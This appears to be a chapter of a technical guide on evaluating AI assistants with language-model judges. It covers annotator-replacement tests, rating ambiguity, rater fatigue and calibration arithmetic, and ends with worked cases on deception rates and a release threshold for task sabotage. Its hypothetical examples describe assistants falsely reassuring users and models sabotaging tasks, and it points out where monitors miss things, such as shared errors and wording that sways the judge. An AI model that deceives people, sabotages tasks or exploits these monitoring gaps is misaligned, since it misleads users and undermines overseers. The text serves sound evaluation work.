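A judge that is less accurate than a human rater can still save money. The developer's judge labels 83% of version A's transcripts correctly, and a careful reader would probably do better. But when PPI++, the correction method described earlier, combines the judge's labels with 200 human labels, the resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 350 human labels alone.

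A judge can also make only as many mistakes as a typical rater and still be unfit to replace people. If its mistakes are misses on version A and false alarms on version B, it could rank the two versions in the wrong order. A team of raters is less likely to do this, because different people tend to make different mistakes. If the developer stops collecting human labels, they also can't notice when the judge's errors change.

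### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a judge can take the place of a typical rater. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels the same items. With three raters called Ana, Ben and Chloe, the test works like this:

1. Leave out Ana. For each transcript, find the share of the other raters who gave the same label as Ana, and the share who gave the same label as the judge.
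2. Count how often the judge matches the others at least as well as Ana does, and how often Ana matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Allow for cost by subtracting a margin, ε, from Ana's result, since a judge's labels are much cheaper. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge beats Ana if its result is higher than her reduced one by more than chance would explain.
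4. Repeat this for Ben and Chloe, with a correction for running several statistical tests.
5. Count the wins. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose the judge and Ana tie on 80 of 100 transcripts, the judge does better on 8 and Ana does better on 12. Ties count for both, so the judge's result is 0.88 and Ana's is 0.92. If Ana is a trained rater, the margin lowers her result to 0.77 and the judge beats her. If she is a crowd worker, the margin lowers it only to 0.82, and the judge's lead is too small to be statistically clear. A judge can therefore pass even though it agrees with the other raters slightly less than Ana does, because the test measures whether it is good enough for its price.

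Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They could run only four of the models on the two image tasks.

| Dataset | What the raters did | Raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Named the relationship between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Assessed chatbots' emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
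| MT-Bench | Compared two conversations with chatbots | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answered yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 4 trained raters | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Labelled sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Worked out the reviews' star ratings | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| SummEval | Scored machine-written summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
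| 10k Prompts | Scored the quality of prompts | 13 trained raters | 2 of 6 |
| Lesion | Scored features of skin lesions in images | 6 trained raters | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Described abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

That makes 25 passes out of 56. When the prompt included four labelled examples, two models also passed on SummEval, leaving MT-Bench as the only dataset where no model passed. Success also varied within a dataset, as when the models passed on the colours of skin lesions but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

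The choice of ε largely determines these results. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The suggested values are also most lenient when the judge is compared with experts. That leniency makes sense if expert time is the main cost, but a developer who wants to know whether an assistant deceives people may worry more about wrong labels. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if the researcher can justify them.

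The six models are now old. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. Its version of the test does not need the same people to label every item, so it suits long transcripts, where each person can read only a few. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, swaps one for the judge's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement statistic described earlier. The judge passes if it is clear that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10%.

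The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%), or 95 (47%) when each used the prompt that worked best for it. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best prompts after seeing the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. The outcome depended more on the dataset than on the judge. Every judge passed on the restaurant reviews, but on a dataset about loneliness, swapping in the best judge's labels lowered alpha from the human raters' 0.90 to 0.61.

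### When the majority is wrong

Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's label. The test therefore penalizes a judge for being right when the majority is wrong. Suppose 15 of 100 transcripts each contain a failed tool call buried in a long log, and all three raters overlook it but label everything else correctly. A judge that labels all 100 transcripts correctly would fail the test, even with the generous margin for experts, while a judge that misses the same 15 failures as the raters would pass.

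The test works well when the majority is usually right. Omar and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with known answers, where the average person is 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people seldom make mistakes on this task, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the judge shares with the raters.

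To show that a judge is better than the human raters, an evaluator needs another way to find out who is right. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found errors in an expert standard by investigating answers that had seemed wrong. They collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists. They asked for numerical answers to avoid needing a language model as a judge, which could have added its own errors.

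GPT-6 Astra, with web access, at first appeared to fail several problems. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions to all but one of these problems. After they corrected these errors, Astra's score was 49 out of 50.

Mistakes in the standard lower the best model's score the most. If five of the reference solutions had stayed wrong, Astra would have scored 44 out of 50. GLM 5.3, which solved 21 problems, would have lost only about two points, because it would have failed most of those five anyway. Likewise, a judge that reads tool logs better than the raters do will appear less accurate each time the raters miss something.

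This doesn't mean a model is usually right when it disagrees with people. The specialists could settle each dispute by redoing a calculation, but there is no equivalent check for whether a vague reassurance is deceptive. The study also tested models' answers to problems, not their labels for other models' transcripts.

It does suggest that disagreements are worth a second look. In the backup calibration set, the judge and the raters disagreed on 25 of 200 transcripts. If an expert reviewer sided with the judge on 10 of them, the judge's accuracy would rise from 87.5% to 92.5%. However, reviewing only disagreements can only raise the judge's accuracy, because any mistakes the judge shares with the raters are among the other 175 transcripts. The reviewer should therefore also reread a random sample of those, without knowing who gave which label.

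### Tired raters

Calderon and colleagues list fatigue and misread instructions among the human problems that language models avoid. Fatigue can distort comparisons between models as well as individual rates. Suppose model A's true deception rate is 0.30 and model B's is 0.20, and raters catch 95% of deceptive transcripts in the morning and 75% in the afternoon, and never flag an honest one. If they read A's transcripts in the morning and B's in the afternoon, they will report rates of 0.285 and 0.15, a gap of 0.135 instead of 0.10. In the opposite order, the gap would be only 0.035.

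Shuffling the transcripts together prevents this bias, although the raters would still miss some deception. The developer can estimate how much they miss by adding a few transcripts with planted faults, which can test both the raters and the judge.

### When people disagree about the concept

More careful reading does not help if experts disagree about what counts as a good response. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust et al., 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to messages about mental health. They used the same detailed scoring guide, but their agreement was poor. The intraclass correlation is near 1 when raters score each response alike and near 0 when their scores have little in common. Here it ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually want at least 0.40.

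The three psychiatrists agreed least on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. Some consistently scored higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described three approaches, one that put safety first, one that put keeping the person engaged first, and one that gave more weight to the person's culture. The sample is too small to show how common such disagreement is, but it does show that training and a shared guide may not remove it. The average of their scores matches none of their views, and a language model judge that reproduced that average perfectly would still not have found the right answer.

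A single rater may consider two labels reasonable, for example when the assistant says "the backup should be fine" after an error. The rater still has to choose one, and people and models may choose differently. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong judge.

Suppose that 20% of transcripts are ambiguous in this way, and that raters always label them "not deceptive". One judge interprets every transcript as the raters do but labels the ambiguous ones "deceptive", so it agrees with the raters 80% of the time. A second judge gets 10% of the clear transcripts wrong but labels the ambiguous ones as the raters do. It agrees with the raters 92% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2), so the developer would choose the second judge.

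Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using these fuller answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), includes simulations of how many ratings each item needs. Decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. The simulated items were often very ambiguous, so the figure would be lower for most real tasks. When the rating form covered every possible view, for instance by adding "maybe", one rating per item was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings on a form that didn't.

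The choice of human raters can also affect whether a judge passes. Omar and colleagues tested language-model judges on DICES-350, a set of conversations that people from 13 demographic groups had rated for safety. Four judges passed when compared with all the raters together. When a judge had to pass in every group, only Gemma 3 12B did, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Studies also vary widely in which qualities they ask people to rate, according to *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which examined 284 papers that used people to evaluate long machine-written texts.

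### What people know that a judge does not

The main argument for human observation is that people know the context and live with the consequences. Jafari and colleagues point out that the same response may help one person and harm another, and that its effects can take months to appear. Clinicians normally also rely on body language and a patient's history.

This is a stronger argument for observing real use than for hiring raters. The psychiatrists in the study saw only text, as a model judge does. A business owner who needs the missing backup knows what harm the false reassurance did, but someone reading the transcript doesn't. However, the study of simulated customers found that people often fail to notice an assistant's mistake at the time, so we can't simply trust field reports over labels based on a tool log.

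Some concepts are defined by human judgement. For example, whether a message would mislead an ordinary owner depends on how ordinary owners would understand it. A language model judge can't be more accurate than owners as a group, but it can predict their majority view better than a single owner would. If 70% of owners would feel misled by a message, a randomly chosen owner gives the majority's answer only 70% of the time, while a good judge might give it nearly always. People still have to supply the standard and update it if their views change.

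Finally, a judge reads text that the target wrote, so the wording of that text can sway its label.

### When calibrated labels are more precise

Whether a judge makes an estimate more precise is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Lee and colleagues compare the variances of two estimates of the deception rate, θ, from the same number of human labels, m. One uses the labels directly, and the other uses them to correct the judge's labels on an unlimited number of runs. With q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, the variances for large random samples are:

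human labels alone: θ(1 − θ) / m

calibrated judge: [(1 − θ) × q₀(1 − q₀) + θ × q₁(1 − q₁)] / (J² × m)

The calibrated judge gives the more precise estimate when its variance is lower. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, that happens when:

J > 1 / √(1 + 4θ(1 − θ))

This formula gives the thresholds mentioned earlier. For a behaviour present in 2% of runs, J must exceed 0.96, so both sensitivity and specificity must be above 0.98. Rare behaviours are difficult because the variance of the human labels is already small, while uncertainty about the judge's false alarms affects almost every transcript.

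The developer's judge does not meet the condition for version A. With 200 random human labels, the calibrated judge gives a margin of ±0.07, while the human labels alone give ±0.06. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would give ±0.03.

PPI++ is less demanding, so whether to use it depends on what the judge costs. Suppose the developer can afford 200 human labels for A. Using part of that budget to have the judge label all 1,000 transcripts is worthwhile if the judging costs less than about 75 human labels, or 12 hours of reading at ten minutes per label. For the behaviour present in 2% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, the limit is about 38 human labels, and a judge will often cost less than that.

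### Five conditions for trusting a comparison

A developer can check each of the following before relying on a judge's labels:

1. The criterion is observable. Two careful readers can settle most cases by pointing to the transcript, for instance to a failed tool call and a later message that the task succeeded.
2. Someone has measured the judge's errors on every configuration in the comparison.
3. The gap is larger than the plausible bias. If neither sensitivity nor specificity differs by more than d between two configurations, unequal errors can shift the labelled gap by at most d. The gap should therefore exceed d plus the margin for chance.
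4. The judge is stable. It gives the same transcript the same label when asked again, and its version does not change. This isn't a given, because Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that judges' scores for the same text varied between runs, in the worst case almost arbitrarily.
5. People read random samples of both flagged and unflagged transcripts. The flagged ones reveal false alarms, and the unflagged ones reveal misses.

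The labelled gap between A and B is 0.07, with a margin of error of about 0.04 at 1,000 runs each. The developer could trust the ranking only if d were below 0.03, and the 200 human labels are far from enough to establish that.

### A change of prompt

Suppose the developer rewrites version B's system prompt and wants to know whether deception has increased. Software engineers call this check a *regression test*, which is unrelated to statistical regression. Automated labels are easier to trust here because both sets of transcripts come from the same model and the same scenarios. If a few dozen flagged and unflagged transcripts from each prompt are similar in style and length, a d of 0.03 is a reasonable working assumption. A rise in the labelled rate from 0.34 to 0.46 would then be a real warning. The developer can easily act on it by going back to the old prompt while someone reads the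 transcripts.

Finding no change is less informative. If both prompts have a labelled rate of 0.34, chance could be hiding a rise of 0.04 in the labelled rate, and unequal errors another 0.03. Dividing the total of 0.07 by a J of 0.70 gives a possible rise of 0.10 in the true rate, which would eliminate B's entire advantage over A. The developer would need more runs, and human labels from both prompts, before calling the new prompt safe.

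### A ranking of rival models

Models from different companies differ in style, response length and the kind of deception they show, and one of them may be related to the judge, so a d of 0.10 is quite plausible. Suppose five models have labelled rates of 0.41, 0.34, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.10. If we add a margin of 0.04 for chance, only gaps above 0.14 are reliable, and the judge can order only 4 of the 10 pairs. The gap between the second and fourth models, for example, is 0.12, which is too small to show which is worse.

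With 200 random human labels per model and PPI++, the evaluator could detect differences of about 0.07 in the true rate, compared with 0.20 with the judge alone, and would not have to guess d. This takes 1,000 human labels in total, from raters who don't know which model wrote what. An evaluator who can't afford them could publish groups of similar models instead of a strict ranking.

### A rare and severe behaviour

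Suppose a developer will not release a model that sabotages its task in more than 1 in 1,000 runs. In 10,000 runs, a judge with a specificity of 0.95 would flag about 500, nearly all of them false alarms, so the share of runs it flags can't show whether the model meets that limit. But the developer can still use the flags to select runs for people to read. Suppose raters read all 500 and find no sabotage.

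The strength of this evidence depends on how much sabotage the judge misses. To estimate this, the developer could plant sabotage in 50 other transcripts. If the judge flags 45 of them, its sensitivity is probably at least 0.80, and the true rate of sabotage is probably below about 1 in 2,700. To reach the same conclusion without the judge, raters would have to read about 8,000 random transcripts and find no sabotage.

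The weak point is the assumption that a model's own sabotage is as easy to spot as planted sabotage. Reading unflagged transcripts tests this only roughly. If people read 300 at random and find no sabotage, up to 1% of the unflagged runs could still contain it, which is about 95 runs when the limit is 10. Lowering that figure to 1 in 1,000 would require reading about 3,000 transcripts. The absence of flags from the judge is therefore not enough to justify a release. A person can confirm a flag by reading the transcript, so a single flag can be enough to stop a release, whatever the judge's error rates are.
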